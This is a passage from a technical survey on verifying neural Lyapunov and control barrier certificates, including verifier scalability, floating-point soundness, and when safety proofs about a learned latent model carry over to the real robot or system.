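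α,β-CROWN also works on boxes, while the Lyapunov condition only has to hold inside a set such as V < ρ, whose shape depends on the network. Earlier methods checked the whole box and then kept the largest set V < c that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues instead use the verifier to prove that every state in the box either has V ≥ ρ, and so lies outside the set, or satisfies two conditions: V decreases at the required rate, and the next state remains in the box. For example, take a system that moves to 0.9 times its current position at each step, with V = x₁² + x₂² and a square box from −1 to 1 on each axis. The earlier methods certify only the largest circle inside the square, about 79% of its area, while Yang and colleagues' condition certifies the whole square.

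The same rewriting works for barriers, where each state in the box must satisfy either φ < 0 or ∇φ·f + αφ ≥ 0. In continuous time, if the certified set touches the edge of the box, the verifier must also show that the system can't leave through that edge. For a control barrier function, the verifier must show that some allowed input satisfies the rate condition. If the motion is linear in the input, the best input lies at a corner of the allowed set, so checking the corners is enough. If a latent model is not linear in the input, checking the corners is still sound because they are allowed inputs, but it may reject a valid barrier for which only an intermediate input works. The discrete-time condition used on camera-driven robots doesn't involve the gradient, because it compares φ at two successive latent states.

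### How large a certificate can be

Vertovec and colleagues ran their verifier and dReal on the same trained networks, for problems with two to four state variables. The last two rows have no dReal result.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Time with bound propagation | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
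| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | – |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | – |

Where both methods finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster. Some of the speedup comes from processing many regions in parallel on a graphics card, although the card was an old consumer model with 6 GB of memory. The networks use the smooth activation function tanh, so the experiment does not compare bound propagation with earlier specialised verifiers for ReLU networks.

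The table also shows two reasons that verification can take longer. A larger network increases the time needed to compute each bound, while a harder condition or more variables increase the number of bounds. The largest network, with about 66,000 weights, needed roughly 16 milliseconds per region but had only 9,142 regions. The case with the longest total time used a much smaller network and needed under a millisecond per region, but it had 3 million regions.

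Yang and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that bound propagation could handle several networks at once. They verified a controller together with an observer, a network that estimates the state from incomplete measurements, for a pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They describe these as the first formal guarantees of their kind for neural controllers without access to the full state. The verifier had to cover the true state and the estimation error together, which doubles the number of variables, from two to four for the pendulum.

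More recent work has not gone far beyond this in dimension. Vertovec and colleagues stop at four variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses a planar quadrotor, which has six variables, for its Lyapunov benchmark. The older benchmarks of Edwards and colleagues and of Ahmed and colleagues reached eight and ten, with small networks or simple templates. In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still called scalability the central obstacle to verifying systems with neural controllers. Their method unrolls the controller and the dynamics over a fixed number of steps and bounds the whole chain together, so it tracks how one step's errors affect the next. It improves on earlier tools but proves safety only up to the last step, whereas a barrier function proves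 it for all time.

These numbers are small compared with other results in network verification. The same competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that a check that needs less computation, based on a single bound on a network's sensitivity, now extends to models with billions of parameters. But those tasks concern small changes to one image at a time, so many neurons never switch between active and inactive, and straight lines fit the network well. A safety certificate has to hold throughout a region large enough to contain every state the system might reach, and straight lines fit the network badly there until the verifier cuts the region into small pieces.

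The number of regions grows exponentially with dimension. Three million regions spread evenly over four variables is about 42 intervals per variable. The same resolution over eight variables would need about 9 trillion regions, and checking them at the speed in the last row of the table would take roughly 200 years. Good splitting rules need far fewer regions than an even grid because they leave large regions whole where the condition holds by a wide margin. In the worst case the growth is still exponential, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

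The latent state in Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's driving task has 544 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half once produces 2⁵⁴⁴ boxes, a number with 164 digits. A certificate that needed few splits, such as one that is close to linear over the whole region, might still be provable, but nothing in the results above suggests that a trained barrier over such a latent state would be so simple. Restricting the verifier to latent points that real states produce might reduce the problem to a few dimensions, but nobody has a usable description of those points for camera images. For now, anyone who wants a proof over a large region has to choose a small latent state, as Lutkus and colleagues did, but compressing to a few numbers raises the risk that the encoder discards something that matters for safety.

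### What "verified" leaves out

Most verifiers prove a statement about a network that computes with real numbers, but the network on a robot uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in single precision. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which can vary on parallel hardware. Running the verifier with perfect precision doesn't help, because the robot's network still rounds its results.

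How much rounding matters depends on which networks the robot runs. A Lyapunov function that proves a fixed controller stable doesn't have to run on the robot, so only the controller's rounding affects the robot. A safety filter evaluates φ at every step, and with a learned representation the encoder runs at every step too, so rounding in either can affect the robot.

Murray tested the effect of rounding on image classifiers, using a certifier whose formal proof assumes real arithmetic. For three ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only for image changes of about two millionths or less, and none among test images at the usual perturbation sizes. He then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, and was able to refute between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates, depending on the network. Szász and colleagues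 also built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the actual outputs. Rounding is therefore a minor concern if the network's owner trained it in the normal way, but a serious one if the network came from an untrusted source.

The remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the output and require the certificate to hold by at least that margin. In the worked example, F is at least 0.1, while single-precision errors in so short a calculation are around a ten-millionth, so the proof still holds. Murray's method does this for whole classifiers in milliseconds per image. He checked the underlying mathematics in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies the method is unverified.

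Verifiers also contain bugs. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 instances with one incorrect result. NeuralSAT came fourth, solving 2,637 with 94 incorrect results, and an early prototype had 955 incorrect results. These counts include counterexamples that a tool claimed to have found but failed to supply. Vibecheck came second with no incorrect results, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote it from their instructions. The field is growing quickly. The 2026 report lists 13 tools, while *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) counted eight teams a year earlier.

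These counts probably miss some errors. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false "verified" only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. In one image benchmark, the designers had filtered out most instances with counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Because of numerical tolerance, earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the problem's constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the original problem exactly.

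A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. A "verified" result needs more evidence, which a verifier could supply by recording its regions and the lines it used in each. A much simpler program could then confirm that the regions cover the domain, that every line is valid and that every bound is positive. For the worked example, the record would be a single interval and the slope 0.5. The checker wouldn't need to know how the verifier found them, so a bug in the search could waste time but wouldn't make the checker accept a false proof. Several groups are working on verifiers that generate such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

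A checked proof still takes the equations of motion as given. In the competition's Lyapunov benchmark, those equations are a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor, so a successful proof applies to that network rather than to the quadrotor itself. Li and colleagues show how to account for outside disturbances, such as wind, by adding them as extra variables. If V must fall by 10% per step apart from what a disturbance adds, and the certified set is V < 1, the disturbance can add up to 0.1 to V per step without pushing the system out of the set. The engineer has to supply that limit, and the extra variables slow verification. With a latent model, the largest disturbance may be the model's own prediction error γ, which a verifier cannot measure from the latent model alone.

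## When does a proof about the latent model hold for the real system?

A barrier proof about a latent model holds for the real system if the barrier has enough margin to absorb the latent model's largest prediction error, γ, and the encoder maps no unsafe real state into that margin. Lutkus and colleagues give a short proof of this. The required margin is Lγ/α, where L bounds the gradient of the barrier φ and α is the barrier rate. Establishing γ is the hard part because it is a maximum over real states, which the encoder was meant to avoid searching.

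### Comparing two systems of different sizes

Suppose the controller computes its input from z. The real state then moves as ẋ = f(x), and the latent model predicts ż = g(z). These two velocities have different numbers of entries, so we can't subtract one from the other. Lutkus and colleagues compare them in two ways.

The first way moves the real velocity into latent space. Let J(x) be the matrix of partial derivatives of the encoder E. When x moves at velocity f(x), the encoded state moves at J(x)f(x). The forward conjugacy error is at most γ if

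‖J(x)f(x) − g(E(x))‖ ≤ γ

for every real state x whose encoding lies in the latent domain. (Two systems are conjugate if a change of coordinates turns one into the other, so γ measures how far the pair is from that.) For a robot that moves in discrete steps, f and g give the next state instead of a velocity, and the condition becomes ‖E(f(x)) − g(E(x))‖ ≤ γ.

The second way moves the prediction into the real space. The pseudo-inverse J⁺ turns a latent velocity into the smallest real velocity that would produce it, and the backward conjugacy error is at most γ if ‖f(x) − J(x)⁺g(E(x))‖ ≤ γ. The two errors can differ a lot. For a system with ẋ₁ = −x₁ and ẋ₂ = 5, an encoder that keeps only x₁, and the latent model ż = −z, the forward error is zero but the backward error is 5, because the real system moves in a direction that the encoder ignores. The transfer theorem works with either error. From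 here on, γ is the bound on the forward error.

A small γ means little by itself. Multiplying the encoder's output by 0.01 makes γ a hundred times smaller, but it also makes the same barrier a hundred times steeper, so Lγ doesn't change. An encoder that maps every state to zero has γ = 0 with the latent model ż = 0. Lutkus and colleagues train a decoder, which reconstructs x from z, partly to prevent this collapse, but their theorem doesn't use the decoder.

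More training can't always reduce γ either. Suppose z records only the height of the coffee in the cup from the first section. In two real states the coffee is at 0.8 and the controller gives the same command, but the coffee is rising at 0.3 per second in one and falling at 0.3 per second in the other. The latent model has to give one prediction for z = 0.8, so it is wrong by at least 0.3 per second in one of the two cases. Removing this error requires an encoder that also records the coffee's velocity.

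Each γ also applies to only one controller, because f and g both include the controller. An engineer who retrains the controller must either establish γ again or take the maximum over every input that any controller might send.

### The transfer step

By the chain rule, the barrier changes along a real trajectory at the rate

d/dt φ(E(x)) = ∇φ·J(x)f(x) = ∇φ·g(E(x)) + ∇φ·[J(x)f(x) − g(E(x))].

The latent proof guarantees that the first term on the right is at least −αφ(E(x)). The bracket in the second term is the model error, whose length is at most γ, and the length of ∇φ is at most L. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so the second term is at least −Lγ. This gives

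d/dt φ(E(x)) ≥ −αφ(E(x)) − Lγ.

When φ = 0, φ can therefore still fall at a rate of up to Lγ, so the real system may leave the set that the latent proof certified. However, the larger set where φ(E(x)) ≥ −Lγ/α is forward invariant for the real system. To show this, let w = φ(E(x)) + Lγ/α. Substituting gives the ordinary barrier inequality, ẇ ≥ −αw, so w stays non-negative if it starts non-negative. The discrete-time version has the same margin.

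In the coffee example, φ = 1 − z, L = 1 and α = 2. If the coffee can rise up to 0.1 per second faster than the model predicts, the margin is 0.1/2 = 0.05, and the coffee may reach 1.05, which is over the rim. Lowering the barrier to φ = 0.95 − z prevents this. The filter then enforces u ≤ 2(0.95 − z), so the real coffee rises at no more than 2(0.95 − z) + 0.1 = 2(1 − z), the bound that the original filter was supposed to enforce.

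The argument uses the latent inequality at points where φ is slightly negative. For the proof to transfer, the verifier may therefore skip only points with φ < −Lγ/α, rather than every point with φ < 0 as in the previous section. At the edge of this enlarged set, where φ = −Lγ/α, the inequality requires φ to rise at a rate of at least Lγ in the latent model, whatever the value of α. In the coffee example, the controller must be able to lower the coffee at 0.1 per second when z = 1.

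Increasing α shrinks the margin only if γ stays the same, and on a real robot it often doesn't. Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, designed a filter for a simulated quadrotor as if it were a point in the plane whose velocity they could set directly. They then used an ordinary flight controller to follow the filter's velocity commands. The quadrotor avoided the obstacle with α = 0.5 and α = 1, but not with α = 2. A filter with a large α intervenes late and changes its commands quickly, and the quadrotor lagged too far behind them. Their theorem therefore requires the tracking error's decay rate to exceed α by a specified amount. On a real hopping robot steered by joystick, they used α = 0.4, and the robot stayed clear of the obstacles.

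### Which latent points are safe?

Forward invariance keeps the real system in the enlarged set, but that set must also exclude every unsafe state. Lutkus and colleagues define the latent safe set as the latent points to which the encoder maps no unsafe state, so a point z shared by a safe state and an unsafe state is outside it. The theorem requires the whole enlarged set, not just the smaller set φ ≥ 0, to lie inside the latent safe set, because model error can carry the real system into the part of the enlarged set where φ < 0, and the encoder may map an unsafe state there.

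Suppose the encoder's estimate of the coffee's height can be wrong by up to 0.1. Coffee above the rim then always has an encoding above 0.9, so every z up to 0.9 is in the latent safe set. With the margin of 0.05 for γ, the barrier becomes φ = 0.85 − z. This keeps z at or below 0.9 and the real coffee at or below the rim. The filter is now more cautious than necessary, since it treats coffee with z = 0.9 as being at the limit even if the real height is only 0.8.

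This definition also rules out the collapsed encoder. If every state maps to zero, unsafe states do too, so zero is not in the latent safe set. An encoder that drops a variable that safety depends on can likewise leave the set empty. The next section replaces this strict rule with a margin.

Computing the latent safe set exactly requires knowing the encoding of every unsafe state. The classifier in Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's system can only approximate this set. If the classifier marks a latent point as safe when some unsafe state maps to that point, the theorem no longer applies.

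### Two cars

Lutkus and colleagues work through a case in which every quantity is known. One car must stay at least 4.5 units away from another, which drives straight at a constant speed of 1. The full state has six numbers, a position and a heading for each car. The encoder, which the researchers chose by hand, keeps three numbers: the position of one car relative to the other and the controlled car's heading. The distance s between the cars depends only on their relative position, so the encoder loses nothing that matters for safety.

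An unmodelled disturbance can push the controlled car in any direction at a speed of up to 1. The latent model leaves it out, so γ = 1. The barrier is a distance minus a constant, so L = 1. With α = 2 the margin is 1/2, and the barrier has to sit at 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. To see why this is enough, note that the filter makes the modelled rate of change of s at least −2(s − 5). The disturbance can subtract 1 from that, which leaves

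−2(s − 5) − 1 = −2(s − 4.5).

When s = 4.5, this is zero, so the cars can't get any closer. In the simulation the disturbance always pushed the controlled car towards the other one, and the car's ordinary controller would have broken the limit on its own. With the filter, the car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5.

The theorem assumes that the enlarged latent set is bounded, but in the example two cars can be any distance apart. The conclusion still holds, because the assumption is there to rule out trajectories that run off to infinity in finite time, and cars with limited speeds can't do that. The example's printed equations of motion also divide by the wheel radius where they should multiply by it. A wheel of radius 0.02 turning at the permitted 5 radians per second has a rim speed of only 0.1, so a real car with such wheels could not get out of the other car's way. This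 error doesn't affect the transfer argument, which takes the equations of motion as given, but the guarantee applies only to a car that can move as the equations describe.

### Stability, and a learned encoder

The same steps work for a Lyapunov function V. If V̇ ≤ −ρV on the latent model, then along real trajectories

d/dt V(E(x)) ≤ −ρV(E(x)) + Lγ.

V therefore falls whenever it is above Lγ/ρ, and the encoded state settles into the region where V ≤ Lγ/ρ. In discrete time, if V shrinks to at most ρ times its value at each step, this threshold is Lγ/(1 − ρ).

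This guarantee applies to E(x) and may imply little about x. Even when γ = 0 and the encoded state approaches zero, the real state may be anywhere that the encoder maps to zero. If an encoder for the cart and pole kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity, a perfect latent proof would show that the pole ends up balanced, but the cart could still roll off the end of its track. Lutkus and colleagues argue that such a loss is unavoidable in general, because an encoder that reduces the dimension always has directions in which x can move without changing z to first order. One exception is the encoder E(x) = ‖x‖², which reduces any state to one number but maps only x = 0 to zero. For the system ẋ = −x, it has an exact latent model, ż = −2z. So compression alone doesn't rule out convergence of the real state, which depends on which states the encoder maps to zero.

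For their cart-and-pole experiment, Lutkus and colleagues learned the encoder, the latent model and the Lyapunov function V. They recorded simulated runs of 16 steps under mostly random forces and kept those in which the pole stayed above horizontal. The training loss included the forward and backward errors over several steps. Training on several steps was critical for keeping even the single-step error low. They then designed a standard linear controller for the latent model and trained V with that model fixed.

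Their estimates were L = 25.60, γ = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85, which put the guaranteed level at

25.60 × 0.0183 / 0.15 ≈ 3.13.

The largest level set that fits inside the domain has V ≤ 6.71. A run that starts there should therefore end up with V at or below about 3.13. The researchers also computed directly how much the model error changed V at each sampled state, which gave a level of 1.93. Lγ is higher because it multiplies the steepest slope of V by the largest model error, as if both occurred at the same state and in the same direction. In simulation, the system converged from a larger region than the theorem covers and reached the target itself.

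These numbers illustrate the theorem but don't prove that the cart and pole are stable, as Lutkus and colleagues acknowledge. They checked γ and the Lyapunov condition on a grid of points and estimated the domain from simulated trajectories. The true maximum error may be larger than the largest error on the grid, and the margin is limited. If the true γ were above about 0.039, a little over twice the estimate, the guaranteed level would exceed 6.71 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

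A rigorous check of the Lyapunov condition would cover only the two latent variables, which the verifiers in the previous section can easily handle, but a rigorous bound on γ would have to cover all four real variables. The transfer theorem therefore allows the search for a certificate to take place in the smaller space, but γ must still be bounded over the full one. This is manageable for the cart and pole because the equations are known. With camera images, it is the main obstacle, which a later section discusses.

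### Older ways to transfer a guarantee

Control theorists transferred guarantees from small models to large systems long before encoders were learned. The simplest case is exact reduction, where J(x)f(x) = g(E(x)) at every state, so γ = 0. This requires all states that share an encoding to have the same encoded velocity, which was not true of the rising and falling coffee. Tabuada, Ames and colleagues point out in *Approximate Reduction of Dynamical Systems* (2007) that few systems allow exact reduction. In one of their examples, a ball slides with friction inside a rotating hoop. No exact model of the ball's angular velocity can leave out its position, because gravity's effect on the ball depends on where it is.

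Tabuada and colleagues bound the distance between the real trajectory and the reduced one for all time. Their bound requires the omitted variables to stay bounded and the reduced model to be stable, meaning that small differences in its inputs never grow into large differences in its state. The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues instead limits the error in velocity at each state, so the real and predicted trajectories may drift far apart as long as neither leaves the certified set. It doesn't require the reduced model to be stable in this sense.

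*Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) develops a related idea, approximate simulation, which requires the outputs of two systems to stay close. Earlier definitions required identical outputs, which is too strict for physical systems. The main tool is a simulation function, which takes one state from each system, bounds the distance between their outputs and decreases as both systems run. An interface translates each input of the simple system into an input for the real one. If the outputs never differ by more than 0.2, an engineer can keep the real system safe by keeping the simple one 0.2 away from every hazard.

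*Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2008) shows how to compute both the simulation function and the interface for linear systems. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (2020) describes finding them in general as a difficult and open problem. *Approximate abstractions of control systems with an application to aggregation* (2018) relaxes the definition of a simulation function by letting its rate of change exceed the usual limit by a residual term, which plays a similar role to Lγ in the transfer theorem.

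Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, combine simulation functions with barriers. They evaluate the simple system's barrier at the simple-system state that best matches the real state, then subtract a margin that grows with the remaining mismatch. Unlike Lγ/α, this margin can vary from state to state, so the filter needs to be conservative only where the two systems match poorly.

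Their quadrotor experiment doesn't test the margin, however, because the simple state consists of the quadrotor's own position and velocity, so the mismatch and the margin are both zero at every state. The proof also wrongly assumes that every input satisfies the barrier inequality, whereas a control barrier function guarantees only that some input does. When the quadrotor is level and flying straight at the centre of an obstacle at its own height, its thrust points upwards and can't slow the approach until the quadrotor tilts. At the edge of the transferred safe set, the inequality then fails for every allowed input, so the transferred function is not a control barrier function. The simulated quadrotor did avoid the obstacles, but the theorem doesn't explain why. In the framework of Lutkus and colleagues, this problem would appear as a large γ, since position and velocity alone don't determine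 how a given thrust accelerates the quadrotor.

All of these results give sufficient conditions, so a guarantee might carry over even when the conditions fail. *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for reduced models that are embedded exactly in the full system. A bounded safe set of the reduced model extends to a safe set of the full system if and only if the original set is asymptotically stable in the full system, meaning that states starting close to the set stay close and converge to it. The condition involves no error bounds or convergence rates. Necessity is partly built into the definition of an extension, which requires its trajectories to converge to the original set. The theorem doesn't construct the extended set or give its size. A learned latent model almost never matches the real system exactly,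 so an engineer using one still needs a numerical margin.

### Predicting a set instead of a point

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, 2025) criticise Lutkus and colleagues for having no sound way to define the latent domain. Reed and colleagues also handle model error differently. When several real states share one latent state z, their next states may have different encodings, so they predict a set containing all these encodings. A model with an error bound instead predicts one point and allows the same error bound γ everywhere.

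One method trains an encoder that is a convex function of its input, which makes it easier to work out where whole regions of real states map in the latent space. For each unsafe region, it encodes a sample of states, takes the smallest convex shape that contains the results, and enlarges that shape slightly. With high confidence, the enlarged shape contains the encoding of every state in the region. The rule for the goal is stricter, and a latent point counts as part of it only if no state outside the goal could map there. A Gaussian process, a regression model that also estimates its own uncertainty, then learns the set of possible next latent states from data.

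Next, the method divides the latent domain into cells and records which cells the system can move to from each one. A standard model-checking program finds the cells from which every possible path reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell. Every real state in the domain that maps to one of these cells also reaches the goal safely, with a confidence that Reed and colleagues set above 99.99%. This approach needs no barrier function, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the latent dimension, and all of their examples use two latent variables.

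Working in the latent space did make verification easier. One test system had six variables, three of which were functions of the other three. A search over all six ran for 3,064 seconds and verified only states that were already in the goal. The latent method verified the entire latent domain in less time. In the largest test, a neural network steered a robot around obstacles using 24 distance readings. These readings and the robot's position formed a state of 26 numbers, which the encoder reduced to two. The method verified about 48% of the latent domain, and building the cells and their connections took about 6,200 seconds.

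The obstacles don't move, so the robot's position determines all 24 readings, and the 26 numbers describe a two-dimensional system. A system with 26 independent variables would be a much harder test. The guarantee also assumes that the engineer knows which states the system can reach in one step from the domain, that the dynamics are smooth with a known limit on how fast they change, and that there is enough data for the Gaussian process to learn an accurate model. The confidence figure covers the sampling of regions, but not the chance that one of these assumptions is wrong. Reed and colleagues list noise and controller design as open problems.

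Some cells would remain unverified even with better predictions. Near one obstacle, Reed and colleagues found two real trajectories that start in the same latent cell, one safe and one unsafe. The method correctly leaves that cell unverified. Smaller cells would help if the two starting states have different encodings, but if the encoder maps both to the same point, no division of the latent space can separate them.

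## What if the encoder discards information that safety depends on?

When an encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same point, a latent barrier gives both the same value, so it is wrong about at least one of them. A guarantee may still be possible if the barrier leaves enough margin for the worst real state that maps to each latent point. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues work out when a finite margin exists, which depends mostly on whether the discarded part of the state decays or grows and whether it affects safety.

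### Fibres and the fibre defect

The fibre of a latent state z is the set of all real states that the encoder maps to z. If the encoder keeps only the height of the coffee, the fibre of z = 0.8 contains every state with the coffee at that height, whether it is rising, falling or still. A controller that uses only z applies the same input in all of these states.

Only some of these states matter, because the system can't reach them all. For each z, choose one state x_z on the fibre as a reference. The fibre defect D(z) is the largest value of

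h(x_z) − h(x)

over all reachable states x on that fibre, and D is the largest D(z) over all fibres. Every reachable state on a fibre therefore has a true safety of at least h(x_z) − D.

This is less strict than the rule of Lutkus and colleagues, which removes a latent point from the safe set if any unsafe state maps to it, even if the system can't reach that state.

### A system that no latent certificate can protect

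The central example has two state variables:

ẋ₁ = u + c·x₂, ẋ₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂.

The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁, but true safety is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, which also depends on x₂. For example, x₁ could be a heater setting that the controller changes through u, and x₂ could be the temperature of a chemical tank above its normal level. The heater warms the tank at a rate b·x₁. The tank cools by itself if a is positive, but if a is negative, the reaction inside produces more heat as it gets hotter.

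If c = 0, the temperature has no effect on the heater setting. Then ẋ₁ = u, the latent model ż = u is exact, and γ = 0. The barrier φ(z) = 1 − z satisfies its inequality whenever u ≤ α(1 − z), as in the first section, so the certificate passes every latent check.

Suppose a = −1, b = 1 and u = 0, and the system starts at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0. The latent state and the barrier φ both stay at 0.5, but the temperature grows as x₂ = 0.5(eᵗ − 1). It reaches 1 after about 1.1 seconds, when the true safety value h falls to zero. After 5 seconds, x₂ is about 74 and h is about −36.

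A better barrier or controller would not help. Suppose two copies of the system start with the same x₁ but with temperatures of 0 and 0.1. They have the same z, so any controller that works from z gives them the same inputs, and their values of z stay equal. Whatever those inputs are, the difference between their temperatures grows as 0.1eᵗ. After 10 seconds it is about 2,200, and the two values of h differ by about 1,100. A valid certificate must not exceed the lower value. Unless the safer copy's h rises without limit, the lower value eventually falls below any given number. A continuous function φ can't fall without limit while z stays in a bounded range, so no continuous certificate exists.

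A monitor placed after the encoder fails for the same reason. If it compares the latent model's predictions with the observed z, the error is exactly zero at every step. If it stores the whole history of z and u, the record is the same for both copies. Unusual inputs can't provoke a visible difference either, because x₂ never affects x₁. A thermometer in the tank would solve the problem, but its reading would have to bypass the encoder or go through a new one.

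Checking a set of possible states instead of a single one helps only when the encoder preserves the differences between those states. *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses this approach for a simulated quadrotor that carries a hanging load through a gate. The method encodes the set of states the quadrotor might be in and evaluates the barrier at the worst point of the result. All five test flights avoided a collision, compared with one in five when the filter checked single states. In the tank example, however, all states with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.8 encode to the single point z = 0.5, so the worst value of φ is still 0.5, the same as for a single state.

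The same failure occurs in the previous section's cart and pole when the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Mootz and colleagues simulated this on a track extending 2 metres either side of the centre, with h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position. Without friction, the cart's position and velocity don't affect how the pole moves under a given force, so an exact latent model exists and a controller can use it to balance the pole. The pole started at the same slight tilt in two runs. The cart started at rest in the centre in the first run, and at 1.5 metres moving at 0.5 metres per second in the second. The latent states and inputs were identical throughout, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8.

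The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues is consistent with this. For every heater setting, some temperature is high enough to be unsafe, so their latent safe set is empty and the theorem gives no guarantee. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) studies a different failure, in which a filter enforces its barrier but lets other parts of the state grow without limit.

### Hidden, unstable and without a floor

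The impossibility result assumes that the state space has an unstable direction that is hidden from the encoder and along which true safety has no lower bound. The guarantee can hold if any one of these three properties is absent.

If c is not zero, x₂ is no longer hidden, because ẋ₁ = u + c·x₂ rearranges to

x₂ = (ż − u)/c.

Given u and a measurement of how fast z changes (ż), a monitor can compute the temperature x₂, but the computation multiplies any measurement error by 1/c. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.005 in ż becomes an error of 0.5 in x₂ and 0.25 in true safety. Learned encoders will often keep a little information about a variable they mostly discard. It is an open question how much measurement time and precision a monitor needs as the amount of information becomes very small.

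Instability matters because a stable hidden variable stays within a known range. If a is positive and z stays at 0.5, the temperature settles at 0.5b/a. The encoder still can't distinguish a hot tank from a cool one, but the engineer can calculate the hottest it could be.

Finally, suppose that overheating can only do limited harm, so that h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·tanh(x₂). Because tanh levels off at 1, the hidden temperature can lower h by at most 0.5 compared with x₂ = 0. At z = 0.5, h stays above zero however large x₂ gets. So the distance between two states on a fibre is a poor measure of the danger. The defect measures how much h changes between them, which can be small even on an infinitely long fibre.

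### A guarantee with two margins

Mootz and colleagues prove a lower limit on true safety when the defect D is finite. The proof keeps the assumptions behind the model-error margin Lγ/α and also requires that the barrier value φ(z) be no greater than the true safety value at the reference state, so φ(z) ≤ h(x_z) for every z.

That last assumption is easy to overlook because the rate condition does not enforce it. In the tank example, φ = 10 − z passes the latent check with a filter that enforces u ≤ α(10 − z). But φ is positive at z = 5, where the system is unsafe even when the temperature is zero.

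The proof then takes three steps. Model error can lower the barrier along a real trajectory, but only to φ(E(x)) ≥ −Lγ/α. The reference state on the same fibre is at least as safe as the barrier's value, so h(x_z) ≥ φ(E(x)). The real state may be less safe than the reference, but by no more than D. Together these give

h(x) ≥ φ(E(x)) − D ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

An engineer can't avoid the second margin by choosing a different reference state. If the reference is the least safe reachable state, D becomes zero, but φ then has to be lower by the same amount to satisfy the calibration assumption.

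The lower limit is negative, so by itself it allows the system to become slightly unsafe. An engineer can correct this by verifying a shifted barrier, φ − Lγ/α − D. If this function also satisfies the barrier inequality on the latent model, the transfer argument shows that the real system stays where φ(E(x)) ≥ D, and true safety is at least zero there. The engineer has to repeat the verification because the shifted inequality requires φ to change at a rate higher by Lγ + αD at every latent point, which the controller may be unable to achieve. If φ never exceeds Lγ/α + D, the shifted barrier leaves no region to certify.

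With c = 0, b = 1 and a = 0.8, the tank now cools by itself. If x₁ stays at 0.5 and the temperature starts anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8, the temperature moves towards 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so its highest possible value is 0.8, at the start. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The barrier is 0.5 and the model error is zero, so true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. It equals 0.1 at the hottest starting state.

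The table shows how slower cooling changes the result for the same starting states. It lists the worst temperatures and safety values that the system reaches or approaches.

| Cooling rate a | Barrier φ | Highest x₂ | Defect D | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | no limit | infinite | no limit |
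| −1 | 0.5 | no limit | infinite | no limit |

At a = 0.25 the hidden temperature is stable and D is finite, yet the system becomes unsafe. So stability ensures that some margin is enough, but the barrier also has to be large enough to allow for that margin.

In the table, x₁ is fixed. If a filter lets x₁ rise to 1, which φ = 1 − z allows, then for a = 0.8 the temperature can approach 1.25 and true safety can approach −0.625. The shifted filter enforces u ≤ α(0.6 − z), which keeps z at or below 0.6. The temperature can then settle no higher than 0.75, so its maximum is still the initial 0.8, and true safety never falls below 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0. The shifted filter also reduces the defect D from 0.625 to 0.4, because D covers only reachable states and a stricter filter makes fewer states reachable.

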